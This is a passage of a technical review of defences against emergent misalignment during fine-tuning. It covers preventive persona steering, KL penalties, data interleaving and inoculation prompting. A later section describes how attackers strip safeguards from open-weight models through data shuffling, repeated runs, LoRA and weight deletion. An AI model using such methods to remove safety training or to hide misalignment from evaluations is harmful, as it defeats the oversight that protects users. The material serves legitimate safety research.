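This gives one vector v per layer. During fine-tuning, the trainer replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

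h̃ = h + c·v

at every token, where c sets the strength. The vector stays fixed and only the LoRA weights learn. After training, the trainer drops the c·v term and the model runs as usual. Steering at use, the older alternative, trains normally and subtracts the vector each time the model generates text.

The extraction method needs a model that will act out the trait. In 1,000 attempts, Qwen3-4B gave no answers that the judge scored as evil, and it refused nearly every time. The vector that Grant and colleagues extracted from these answers separated refusals from ordinary answers, and steering with it gave no protection. They got a working vector by running Qwen3-4B on evil answers that a larger model had written.

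### A model with one number

Suppose that a trait depends on a single activation, which starts at 0. The fine-tuning data pull it towards a target t. Training changes the weights so that they add an amount w, and steering adds s. The activation during training is then w + s, and a simple loss is

½ (w + s − t)².

Its gradient with respect to w is w + s − t, so training stops at

w = t − s.

Suppose the training data pull the activation along a persona direction from 0 to 2. Without steering, the weights learn +2 and the finished model has the trait. With a steering term of 2, the activation is on target before the first update, so the gradient is zero and the weights learn nothing. With a steering term of 3, the activation starts too high, and the weights learn −1 to bring it down. When the trainer removes the steering, the model shows less of the trait than it did before fine-tuning. With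 clean data, whose target is 0, the same steering term makes the weights learn −3, an even larger shift away from the trait.

If the trainer penalizes drift by adding ½λw² to the loss instead of steering, w settles at t/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, this is 1 on the bad data and 0 on the clean data. The penalty never fully stops the trait, but it never pushes the model past its starting point. Steering can cancel the pull completely, but only if s equals t, and the trainer doesn't know t.

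Several measurements by Grant and colleagues are consistent with this picture. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 answers full of malicious advice, such as one that recommends manipulating and isolating a person to make them more open to other perspectives. Ordinary training moved the model's activations 5.7 further along the evil vector than they were in the starting model. After training with steering at c = 2, removing the vector left the activations 7.0 lower than in the starting model, so the weights had learned a negative shift along the vector.

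The formula also doesn't depend on the starting value of w, so steering should remove a trait the model already has. Grant and colleagues took a model they had already made evil (scoring 91.7 out of 100 on their evil score) and continued training it on the same kind of data. With steering, its score fell to about 30, close to the 33.3 reached at the same steering strength when training started from the ordinary model. At the strengths they tried in both settings, the two reductions differed by at most 2.8 points.

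### What the one number leaves out

The one-number model underestimates how much steering is needed. In that model, the loss on the evil data is lowest when s equals t, and the weights should then learn nothing. The measured loss was lowest at a steering strength of 0.75, but at a strength of 1 the trained model still scored 63.3 for evil, compared with 91.7 without steering. The score was 33.3 at a strength of 2 and fell to 2.8 only at 9.

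One reason may be that the target differs from token to token, while the steering term is the same everywhere. Suppose training pulls the activation to 4 on half the tokens and to 0 on the other half, and s = 2. The average pull left after steering is zero, but weights that can distinguish the two kinds of token will learn +2 on the first and −2 on the second, so the trait survives in some contexts. Grant and colleagues found that what remained did depend on context. When they tested the steered model with a system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) different from the one used in training, its evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8, while the unprotected model's score fell by only 6.7 points.

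The trait may also depend on directions other than the persona vector. The choice of direction clearly matters, though, because steering with a random vector of the same length left 98% of the evil expression that ordinary training produced, and steering with a sycophancy vector left 95%.

Behaviour also does not change linearly with the activation. An evil score cannot fall below zero, so steering may push a model far past its starting point without changing the score. The overshoot is easier to see with optimism, because the starting model already scored 77.7. Training on optimistic answers raised this score to 88.7, while the same training with steering against optimism left it at 67.5, below where it started. Training at a steering strength of 100 produced a model that wrote only strings of unconnected words and code fragments.

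The vector also affects behaviour other than the trait. To measure this side effect, Grant and colleagues rewrote all the evil answers in capital letters. A perfectly selective defence would let the model learn to write in capitals without learning to be evil.

| Steering strength | Evil score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
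| 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |

At some strengths, steering blocks some of the malice and little of the harmless habit of writing in capitals, but no strength blocks nearly all of the malice and spares the capitals. The test is hard because the training data contained no example of either trait without the other.

The effect of a given steering strength also varies by trait and model. With a vector at one layer and a strength of 6, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still scored 55.8 for evil. In Qwen2.5-7B, even a strength of 9 lowered the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

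### Learning new facts without learning to invent them

In follow-up experiments in September 2025, Chen and Arditi ran a more useful test of whether a model can learn something worthwhile while steering blocks a side effect. During training, a true fact that the model has never seen is much like an invented one, because the model previously had no grounds to state either. Training on new facts may therefore teach the facts, or it may make the model generally more likely to state things it doesn't know.

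They collected 1,000 facts about events after the training cutoff of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, turned each into 20 question-answer pairs, and fine-tuned the model on them. They tested recall with a new phrasing of each question. To measure hallucination, they used another model to score 200 answers to separate questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Here they steered at every layer, while Grant and colleagues steered at only one.

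| Training | Strength | Hallucination score | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | about 20 | about 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | raised | 93% |
| Ordinary, then steering at use | 2.0 | about 20 | 37% |
| Preventive steering | 1.25 | about 20 | 79% |

The comparison is fair because it uses each method at the strength that brought hallucination back to its starting level. At those strengths, preventive steering kept about 84% of what ordinary fine-tuning had gained, and steering at use kept about 36%. Steering at use also lowered MMLU accuracy substantially, while preventive steering hardly changed it. A plausible reason is that subtracting a vector at use disturbs every answer, including those that recall the new facts, while preventive steering lets the weights adapt to the disturbance during training and then removes it. The 14-point loss still matters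 to someone who fine-tuned the model only to teach it the facts.

Chen and Arditi also steered during training on data that did not cause the problem, which is the case where the one-number model learns −3. They used two medical datasets, one of correct answers and one that the model had written itself, so that training on it would not shift its behaviour. Without steering, neither dataset raised evil, sycophancy or hallucination. With steering, evil stayed near zero, but sycophancy and hallucination fell from their starting levels to about zero. The one-number model predicts an overshoot in the same direction.

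MMLU accuracy barely changed, and Chen and Arditi conclude that steering is unlikely to harm performance on clean data, at least by that measure. But MMLU may not detect excessive caution. A model that declined to answer whenever it was slightly unsure would have a hallucination score near zero and could still do well on a multiple-choice test, where it has to pick an option.

### What happens to refusal

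Tests of general knowledge and the target trait don't show whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. They fine-tuned each model separately on data that teach sycophancy and data that teach hallucination. During training they added the matching persona vector at one layer, at strengths from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. At each strength they measured attack success on HarmBench, a harmfulness score on StrongREJECT, and compliance with the unsafe prompts in XSTest, along with the trait, coherence and MMLU.

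| Training data and vector | Model | HarmBench attack success, strength 0 | HarmBench attack success, strength 3 | Trait, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
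| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

Steering against hallucination cut attack success by 39 to 85 points but left most of the hallucination in place. Most of the drop came at strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96% on every model. The vector evidently affected refusal more than hallucination. The hallucination vector separates confidently made-up answers from other answers, and admitting ignorance has something in common with declining a request. If the vector pushes the model towards answering whatever the question, fine-tuning would adjust the weights to compensate, making the model answer less readily, and this could restore refusals. Nobody has tested this explanation.

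The training data also matter. Without steering, the Llama model trained on hallucination data fulfilled 61% of HarmBench requests, while the one trained on sycophancy data fulfilled 8%. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data weakened refusal and that steering mostly reversed this. But they report no attack success for the original models, so it is hard to tell whether steering restored refusal to its original level or raised it further. They also scored only the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark designed mainly to detect needless refusals, so none of their three safety measures would show whether a model had become too cautious.

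Even for hallucination, results varied by benchmark. On the two Qwen models, scores on HarmBench and StrongREJECT came close to zero, while compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts levelled off at roughly 25% to 30% for the smaller model and 37% to 43% for the larger. On Llama, attack success fell to a low of 14.5% at a steering strength of 2.25, then rose again at higher strengths.

With sycophancy steering, the disagreement went as far as the direction of change:

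- On Llama, HarmBench attack success rose by 3.7 points, while XSTest compliance fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%.
- On the smaller Qwen model, HarmBench and StrongREJECT both fell, the latter from 17% to 5%, but XSTest compliance rose slightly.
- On the larger one, HarmBench did not change, StrongREJECT fell from 67% to 61%, and XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%.

Depending on which of these tests is run, sycophancy steering appears to make a model safer, less safe or neither. Coherence and MMLU scores did not reveal the changes in safety, since MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points within any sweep.

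Each point in these sweeps comes from a single training run, and Tang and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The fall in attack success under hallucination steering is large and appears on all three models, so it is probably real. The rise of 3.7 points on Llama could easily be ordinary variation between runs. They chose the layers for the 14-billion-parameter model by scaling up from the smaller one, so a better layer might suppress the traits more.

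The weak effect on hallucination itself seems to contradict Chen and Arditi's result, where steering brought hallucination back to its starting level. Two differences between the experiments could explain this. Chen and Arditi steered at every layer and trained on true facts, which raised hallucination only as a side effect. Tang and colleagues steered at one layer and trained on data made to teach hallucination. Grant and colleagues, who also steered at one layer and used such data, found a similarly weak effect.

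### Whether the gradient loses its reason to act

The usual explanation of preventive steering has two versions. In the first, the vector supplies the trait, so the gradient does not push the weights along that direction. In the second, given in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, the vector supplies so much of the trait that training moves the weights in the opposite direction to compensate. The one-number model shows the first effect at s = 2 and the second at s = 3.

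Grant and colleagues measured which version happens. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations and took the cosine between its negative (the direction in which training would push the activations) and the evil vector. Without steering, the average cosine on the evil data was +0.0122, so training pushed towards the trait. With steering at a strength of 2, it was −0.0214, so training pushed away from the trait, which fits the second version. The loss on the evil content also rose, from 3.70 to 3.97. It should have dropped if the vector simply accounted for that content.

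The cosines are tiny because most of the gradient concerns other things, but the sign of the component along the evil vector can still decide the outcome. One experiment tested this by editing the gradient during one pass through the data, leaving the activations alone. Forcing the component to push against the trait at every layer gave an evil score of 0.5 instead of 90.0. Forcing it to push towards the trait gave a score of 97.7 even when the training data was harmless, but also cut coherence from 89.4 to 31.0. Keeping up either kind of forcing for longer broke the model.

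Deleting the gradient's component along the vector altogether gave an evil score of 89.6, almost the same as with no intervention. This is evidence against the first version, because the model still learned the trait, presumably through other directions. Deleting the component during steering raised the evil score from 23.6 to 43.2, so the reversed push accounts for part of the protection and something else accounts for the rest.

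A related method offers another way to separate the two effects. Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it as removing the directions of an unwanted concept from the activations during training. The trainer replaces the activation h with h − VVᵀh, where the columns of V are those directions. This changes what the later layers receive and stops any gradient from flowing back through those directions.

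The method's developers tested the two effects separately on the two models from their original work, a Qwen and a Mistral model. To keep only the first effect, they subtracted the same component but treated it as a constant when computing gradients, so that training could still push along the directions. This worked almost as well as the full method on one model but did not reduce misalignment at all on the other. For the second model, they then left the activations intact and cut only the gradients, which recovered most of the benefit. They do not know why a different effect dominates in each model.

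One possible reason is that setting an activation to zero is a kind of steering. If the trait activation in the starting model is −1, setting it to 0 adds 1 in the direction of the trait, which is preventive steering with s = 1. If it starts at +1, setting it to 0 steers away from the trait, and under the one-number model the weights would then learn more of it. The developers of persona vectors suspected the first case when they found that ablation worked against evil and sycophancy, because the starting model's activations were negative along both vectors. Checking the sign in the two models where the effects differed would be easy, but nobody seems to have published such a check.

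The gradient-only result also has to fit with Grant and colleagues' finding that deleting the gradient along the evil vector had no effect. The results may differ because of which directions were removed. Grant and colleagues removed one direction, found by prompting. The ablation experiments removed several, found by comparing the model's activations before and after an ordinary fine-tuning run, so they covered the directions that training had actually used. Blocking gradients probably works only if the trainer knows those directions. Preventive steering doesn't require this knowledge, because several vectors may produce similar misbehaviour, and adding any one of them can supply it, even one that training would not have used. This would explain why a vector found from a handful of prompts works for steering but not for blocking gradients.

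Deleting directions can also harm the task, which may need them. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* therefore edits the gradients instead, so that the model can still use whatever those directions carry. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), projecting activations during training prevented broad misalignment entirely, but the model also lost the narrow behaviour that the data were teaching. A milder constraint, which only stopped the fine-tuned weights from writing into the directions shared by misaligned models, lowered the measured tendency to broad misalignment by 0.541. The same constraint on random directions lowered it by 0.149, so some of the benefit did not depend on which directions were constrained. The milder constraint also made the model worse at playing a capable bad author on request.

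Preventive steering deletes nothing, but it relies on training data that the vector doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training examples, and *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* found that adding an evil vector in this setting could stop the model from learning the task at all.

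## Five methods compared on the same training data

Most results so far come from each method's developers, using their own data and baselines. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues instead compared several methods on the same data: a KL penalty, the activation penalty LDIFS, preventive steering, and interleaving, which mixes a small amount of safe data into the training set. They also ran one test of inoculation prompting. They had no anchor of their own, but they developed a way to choose the safe data and concluded that this worked best.

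They had in mind a company that fine-tunes models on data its customers upload and wants one defence for every customer. Such a defence has to meet four requirements:

- It should prevent emergent misalignment, so that a model trained on harmful data in one field doesn't behave harmfully elsewhere.
- It should still let the model learn the narrow behaviour in the data.
- It should let the model learn harmless tasks as well as it would without a defence.
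- It should keep the model's answers coherent.

Kaczér and colleagues want a defence to preserve the narrow behaviour, even though it is harmful in these tests, because they use it to check whether the defence is selective or simply stops the model from learning.

### The harmful datasets

Kaczér and colleagues used four datasets, each with 6,000 questions and subtly harmful answers. One is the insecure code from Betley and colleagues. The other three contain bad legal, medical and security advice and come from *Thought Crime* (Chua, Betley and colleagues, 2025). Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA for one pass through 5,400 examples from each dataset. They then asked the model 24 general questions and 30 held-out questions from the field it had trained on.

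GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence. Incoherent answers therefore never count as misaligned, which can make a method look safer than it is.

The table gives the share of misaligned answers to the general questions. The last column gives the share of incoherent answers, averaged over the four datasets. In both interleaving rows, the added safe data equals 5% of the training set.

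| Training | Code | Legal | Medical | Security | Incoherent, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 25.3% | 19.8% | 26.3% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 0.4% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| LDIFS | 3.6% | 26.8% | 20.2% | 24.4% | 17.8% |
| Preventive steering | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 4.1% |
| Interleaving, random safe data | 0.6% | 2.3% | 4.4% | 1.4% | 18.5% |
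| Interleaving, selected safe data | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 13.4% |

Fine-tuning on correct answers from the same fields left misalignment at 1.3% or lower, so the harmful answers caused most of the emergent misalignment. Steering and selected interleaving removed about 95% of it, and the KL penalty removed a little over 90%. An earlier version of the study also tested Safe LoRA, which did not prevent emergent misalignment.

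LDIFS had little effect, but the strengths tested may have been too low. Kaczér and colleagues tried five strengths from 0.01 to 1.0, and none changed the broad or the narrow behaviour much. A penalty strong enough to matter should affect at least one of the two. Lu and colleagues, whose activation penalty did work, set its strength to 50, although the two scales are not directly comparable.

### What the methods suppress along with the harm

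The next table gives the share of misaligned answers to questions from the training field. Here, a rate close to that of ordinary fine-tuning means that the method did not interfere with learning from the training data.

| Training | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51.6% | 22.7% | 51.7% | 16.8% |
| KL penalty | 25.7% | 8.7% | 35.8% | 6.6% |
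| LDIFS | 53.0% | 22.0% | 51.3% | 17.7% |
| Preventive steering | 51.3% | 3.9% | 29.7% | 6.2% |
| Interleaving, random safe data | 51.7% | 21.2% | 52.0% | 17.2% |
| Interleaving, selected safe data | 52.8% | 21.7% | 52.4% | 18.2% |

The KL penalty cut the narrow behaviour by 31% to 62%. Steering did not reduce the insecure code but removed more than 80% of the bad legal advice. This may be because the steering vector represents evil, and advice that harms the person asking is probably closer to that direction than a security flaw in a program is.

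Interleaving hardly changed the narrow behaviour, which is a success by the study's standard. But a company that didn't know its customer's data were harmful would end up with a model that still gives bad legal advice about a fifth of the time. The KL penalty and steering would give that company a safer model, though they are less selective.

Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not resolve this on the medical data. With λ = 0.03, the model kept the narrow behaviour (52.5%) but still gave misaligned answers to 10.3% of the general questions. With λ = 0.3, it gave no misaligned answers to those questions, but the narrow behaviour fell to 6.6%. Soligo and colleagues (2026) offer a reason for this trade-off in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They found that a KL penalty can produce a model that is misaligned only in the narrow field, but that general misalignment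 reaches a lower loss and withstands disturbance better, so training favours the general version unless something prevents this. Turner, Soligo and colleagues had reported in 2025 that a little further training without the penalty was enough to make the narrow version general.

### Choosing the safe data

Interleaving is the baseline for judging an anchor, because it needs no access to the model's internals and no reference model during training. Earlier work had added safe answers from the same field as the harmful ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that this helped with code, but that with medical misinformation a model became misaligned even when half the data were safe. Kaczér and colleagues instead used general data, which a company can add without looking at what the customer uploaded. They took it from the harmless part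 of WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic collection of requests and answers.

They select examples by perplexity, which measures how unlikely a model finds a text. For an answer of n tokens it is

exp( −(1/n) Σₜ log p(tokenₜ) ),

so a model that gives every token probability 1/2 has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives every token 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. The selection works as follows:

1. Take a large pool of harmless examples and several models that have already become misaligned. Their cost estimate assumes 10,000 examples and three such models.
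2. Compute the perplexity of each example under the aligned model and under the misaligned ones.
3. Keep the examples with the largest gap between the two.
4. Remove refusals from what remains.

Training on answers with a large gap in probability between the two kinds of model directly counteracts the damage, because harmful training makes those answers much less likely. If both kinds of model are equally likely to give an answer, harmful training hasn't changed its probability, so training on it does little to prevent the damage.

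Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring the pool takes 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with 80 GPU-hours for a hundred customers' fine-tuning runs. Their estimate leaves out training the three misaligned models, which would take about 2.4 GPU-hours at the same rate, still only 3% of the total.

Results in the appendix can be used to separate the effects of the parts of the procedure. The table averages results over the four harmful datasets and adds a variant in which the starting model writes the safe answers. The column headings give the percentage of safe data added.

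| Safe data | 7B, misaligned, 5% | 7B, misaligned, 20% | 7B, incoherent, 20% | 32B, misaligned, 5% | 32B, misaligned, 20% | 32B, incoherent, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.2% | 1.2% | 29.6% | 5.2% | 1.6% | 7.2% |
| Largest perplexity gap | 2.3% | 0.5% | 16.5% | 11.3% | 1.6% | 9.4% |
| Largest gap, refusals removed | 1.0% | 0.5% | 12.8% | 4.5% | 0.8% | 8.2% |
| Written by the starting model | 2.4% | 1.9% | 14.5% | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

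With 5% added data, selecting safe examples by perplexity gap alone did not reduce misalignment on the 7-billion-parameter model, and it did worse than random selection on the 32-billion-parameter model. The improvement came from removing refusals. Refusals probably have a large gap because harmful training makes them less likely. Selecting by gap alone may therefore fill the safe data with needless refusals of harmless requests. With more safe data, selecting by gap improved coherence on the smaller model. On the larger model, selection did not improve coherence, and 5% safe data was too little for any variant.

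The answers written by the starting model were far more coherent than the rest on the 32-billion-parameter model. This variant is closer to an anchor than it looks. If y is an answer drawn from the starting model's probabilities p, and q are the tuned model's probabilities, the average training loss on such answers is

−E_{y∼p}[ log q(y) ] = KL(p‖q) + H(p),

where H(p), the entropy of p, doesn't depend on the tuned model. Training on the starting model's own answers is therefore a KL penalty in another form, estimated from samples. It covers harmless requests from outside the customer's data, whereas the explicit KL penalty in this study acts on the customer's own examples. This difference also explains why interleaving leaves the customer's task free to change.

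### Harmless tasks

To test whether the defences prevent useful learning, Kaczér and colleagues built a set of arithmetic exercises in which the operators change meaning. In the version that swaps addition and multiplication, the expression (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 8 instead of 10. A harder version also swaps subtraction and division, and in the hardest, each of the four operators takes the meaning of the next in a cycle. The model has to learn to give answers that are wrong in ordinary arithmetic.

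They also used FoQA, a set of questions in Faroese about short passages. Faroese has about 70,000 speakers, so a model is unlikely to have seen much of it in training. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched exactly.

| Training | Normal operators | + and × swapped | Both pairs swapped | All four changed | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
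| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.0% | 30.0% | 34.3% | 37.7% | 41.6% |
| KL penalty | 48.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 44.6% |
| LDIFS | 36.0% | 29.4% | 34.9% | 37.7% | 39.5% |
| Preventive steering | 36.8% | 34.9% | 31.8% | 39.2% | 48.8% |
| Interleaving, selected safe data | 37.1% | 36.1% | 32.5% | 38.5% | 40.3% |

With the KL penalty, the model learned none of the new rules and scored the same as the starting model. It did best on ordinary arithmetic, where staying close to the starting model is an advantage.

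The failure is more complete than the one-token example of a KL penalty would predict. In that example, with λ = 0.1, the right token gets a probability of 0.91 even if the starting model gave it almost none. Errors at that rate would add up over several steps of working, but not enough to bring accuracy to zero. The penalty may have been much stronger relative to the task loss than λ = 0.1 suggests, for example if the training program summed the penalty over tokens but averaged the task loss. A smaller λ might have let the model learn the new arithmetic, but the medical results suggest it would also have protected safety behaviour less.

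The KL penalty did no harm on the Faroese questions, even though the starting model got none of them right. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how much it would interfere with real tasks. The Faroese and arithmetic tasks may differ less in difficulty than in what the model has to change. The Faroese answers are phrases from the passage, so the starting model may have roughly located them but got their exact form wrong. The arithmetic task requires the model to contradict something it has learned thoroughly.

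Steering raised the Faroese score by seven points, and a repeat with five runs per setting confirmed the gain. In the repeat, the score rose steadily with steering strength, from 40.7% without steering to 48.9% at strength 5, while inoculation prompting reached 43.2%. Nobody knows why steering with an evil vector helps a model answer questions in Faroese, but Kaczér and colleagues suggest that it may prevent overfitting.

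### Reinforcement learning

Steering did much worse in reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on 1,000 school mathematics problems with GRPO. This method has the model write several answers to each problem and reinforces those that earn more reward than the others.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.3% |
| GRPO without a defence | 90.7% |
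| GRPO with the KL penalty | 87.7% |
| GRPO with steering, strength 1 | 66.0% |
| GRPO with steering, strength 5 | 38.3% |
| GRPO with interleaving, 5% | 91.3% |
| GRPO with interleaving, 20% | 93.7% |

Each result is the average of three runs. The test set was 100 problems according to the captions, but the full set of 1,319 according to the appendix. If it was 100, the three-point loss with the KL penalty is too small to mean much, but steering clearly failed either way.

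The appendix reports that accuracy collapsed with steering and that the course of training depended heavily on the random seed, but it doesn't explain why. One likely cause is that the vector is active while the model writes its answers. If it makes those answers worse, few correct ones are left to reinforce. The model would then learn little mathematics from the reward, since a correct answer earns at most 3 of the 9.5 possible points and most of the rest depends on the format. This doesn't explain why the model ended up far below its starting accuracy at strength 5. The weights may have adapted to the vector's presence and worked badly once it was removed.

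### How far the ranking holds

Apart from the reinforcement learning and the repeated Faroese test, most scores come from single runs. The same KL setting on legal advice gave 2.2% misalignment in the main results and 3.0% in the appendix, so a one-percentage-point difference between methods means little. The models are small and all come from the Qwen2.5 family. Kaczér and colleagues checked the automated judge by rescoring some answers with GPT-4o, which changed the absolute scores but not the ranking.

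The methods are also sensitive to their settings. Steering on the code data gave 55% incoherent answers at strength 1, 26% at strength 3 and 3% at strength 5. Kaczér and colleagues chose each method's setting using the same four datasets they reported results on, which makes every tuned method look somewhat better than it would on a new dataset.

Later comparisons support parts of the ranking. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting*, tested a KL penalty, preventive steering, inoculation prompting and concept ablation in nine setups with five model families. Their own method trains a LoRA adapter on the unwanted trait, keeps it attached and frozen while a second adapter learns the task, and then discards the first. It works like preventive steering, but with a learned change to the weights instead of a fixed vector. The adapters balanced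 keeping wanted traits and suppressing unwanted ones better than the other four methods did, though with wide confidence intervals. No version was best at everything, and versions that kept more of the wanted behaviour generally suppressed less of the unwanted. The comparison did not include interleaving, so it is unclear whether the adapters would beat it.

Inoculation prompting seems to depend on how well the prompt brings out the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts meant to produce emergent misalignment often failed to do so, perhaps because the model refused to follow them. But in *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strong prompt reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less in three 6.9-billion-parameter models.

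One result counts against general safe data as the best choice. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, which also causes emergent misalignment, and mixed in examples of the model reporting on itself. These self-reports worked better than both ordinary harmless data and inoculation prompting. However, the largest mixture added 50% more examples, and the test used only one harmful dataset.

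A more serious concern is that the general questions may miss misalignment that appears only with certain prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models trained on a mixture of harmful and harmless data can behave well on standard questions, then become broadly misaligned again when the prompt contains cues from the harmful data. The same happened with inoculation prompting. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this for two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models. Prompts brought the suppressed behaviour back more strongly when they produced internal states similar to those during training, even if the wording was different.

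Interleaving could therefore score low partly because the test questions look nothing like the harmful data. *Conditional misalignment* did not test KL penalties or preventive steering. These may leave less misaligned behaviour to bring back, since both usually weakened the narrow behaviour as well in the tests by Kaczér and colleagues. The first case to check would be steering on insecure code, where the model gave almost no misaligned answers to general questions but still wrote insecure code as often as it did without a defence.

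## Fine-tuning by someone who wants the safeguards gone

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers fixed the training recipe in advance. Protection usually weakened with more harmful examples, more passes through the data or a higher learning rate. Someone trying to remove a model's safeguards can choose some or all of these, and which anchors still work depends on how much that person controls.

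### Three levels of control

When an attacker controls only the data uploaded to a provider, the provider chooses the loss, the learning rate and the length of training, so it can use any kind of anchor. The attacker still decides how many harmful examples to include and how to disguise them. An anchor can fail even if the attacker doesn't know it exists, as Lee and colleagues' freeze failed at 100 harmful examples.

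Some fine-tuning services also let customers set the learning rate or the number of passes. The anchor still operates, but the attacker controls how strongly and for how long training works against it. The effect depends on the anchor. In the one-token example, a KL penalty with λ = 10 holds compliance at 14% however long training runs. The token-wise objective only slows harmful learning, so every extra pass weakens its protection. A frozen weight keeps its value, but longer training gives the other weights more time to change in ways that bypass it. A provider can limit the problem by capping these settings.

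An attacker who holds the weights can leave out all such anchors. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench* that repairs after fine-tuning are unavailable too, since they also need someone in central control. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that the developer also cannot check who uses the model or screen its inputs and outputs.

| The attacker controls | Anchors applied during fine-tuning | Protection built into the weights | Screening of data and outputs |
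|---|---|---|---|
| The data | Work as the provider set them | Has to survive the provider's recipe | Possible |
| The data and settings | Work, under pressure the attacker chooses | Has to survive the attacker's settings | Possible |
| The weights | Absent | Has to survive any change at all | Impossible |

An attacker who has the weights can also attack a model without fine-tuning it, by deleting some of the weights, as Wei and colleagues did, or by altering the activations while the model runs. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, raised attack success on models with built-in defences against fine-tuning from below 10% to between 16% and 96% without any fine-tuning.

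### Repeating the original tests

Doubts about built-in protection go back to *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), first circulated in 2024. The study re-examined RepNoise and TAR, whose developers had specified which attacks they meant to resist. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR's developers had claimed resistance for up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps, although in their published paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claim only hundreds.

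In their first experiment, Qi, Wei and colleagues kept the released models, code and settings, but shuffled the training data and ran each attack five times. The original test programs had fed the data to the model in the same order every time, so each attack had only one possible outcome. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the unprotected Llama-2-7B-Chat. For TAR, they repeated three attacks of 1,000 steps. In the original tests, two of these had failed completely and the third had brought accuracy on hazardous biology questions to about 45%. In the repeat, the best run of each attack brought accuracy above 60%, close to the model's accuracy before TAR.

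Other small changes had similar effects. Attacks succeeded more consistently with a widely used training library than with the developers' own code. TAR's protection largely disappeared when the schedule kept the first few training steps stable, so it seems to have depended partly on training becoming unstable in those steps. An early version of the TAR model scored no better than guessing when graded only on its first token, but above 45% when prompted in its usual chat format and graded on its whole reply.

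Qi, Wei and colleagues also tested whether these methods remove harmful knowledge, as their developers had intended. If the knowledge were gone, training on text that doesn't contain it couldn't bring it back. But training on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions, and training on harmless text largely restored the TAR model's score on the hazardous biology questions. The knowledge had evidently stayed in the weights, though the models had stopped using it.

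### What a single test can establish

Calling a safeguard durable means claiming that it resists every attack within some range. A test with one dataset, one learning rate and one budget shows only that the safeguard resists that one attack. Showing that a safeguard fails is much easier, because one successful attack is enough.

Random variation makes the gap larger. Suppose an attack works in one run out of five, and the attacker can check whether it worked. The chance of at least one success in n independent runs is

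1 − (1 − 0.2)ⁿ,

which is 67% for five runs and 89% for ten. An evaluator who reports the average of the runs would describe this defence as fairly strong, though it would stop almost nobody who was willing to repeat the attack.

Averaging over different attacks misleads in the same way. TAR's developers reported a mean over 28 attacks in their main results. In the biology case, 20 of the 28 were fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, which the developers had found largely breaks the safeguard. The average therefore gave very little weight to the most effective attack, which is the one an attacker would use.

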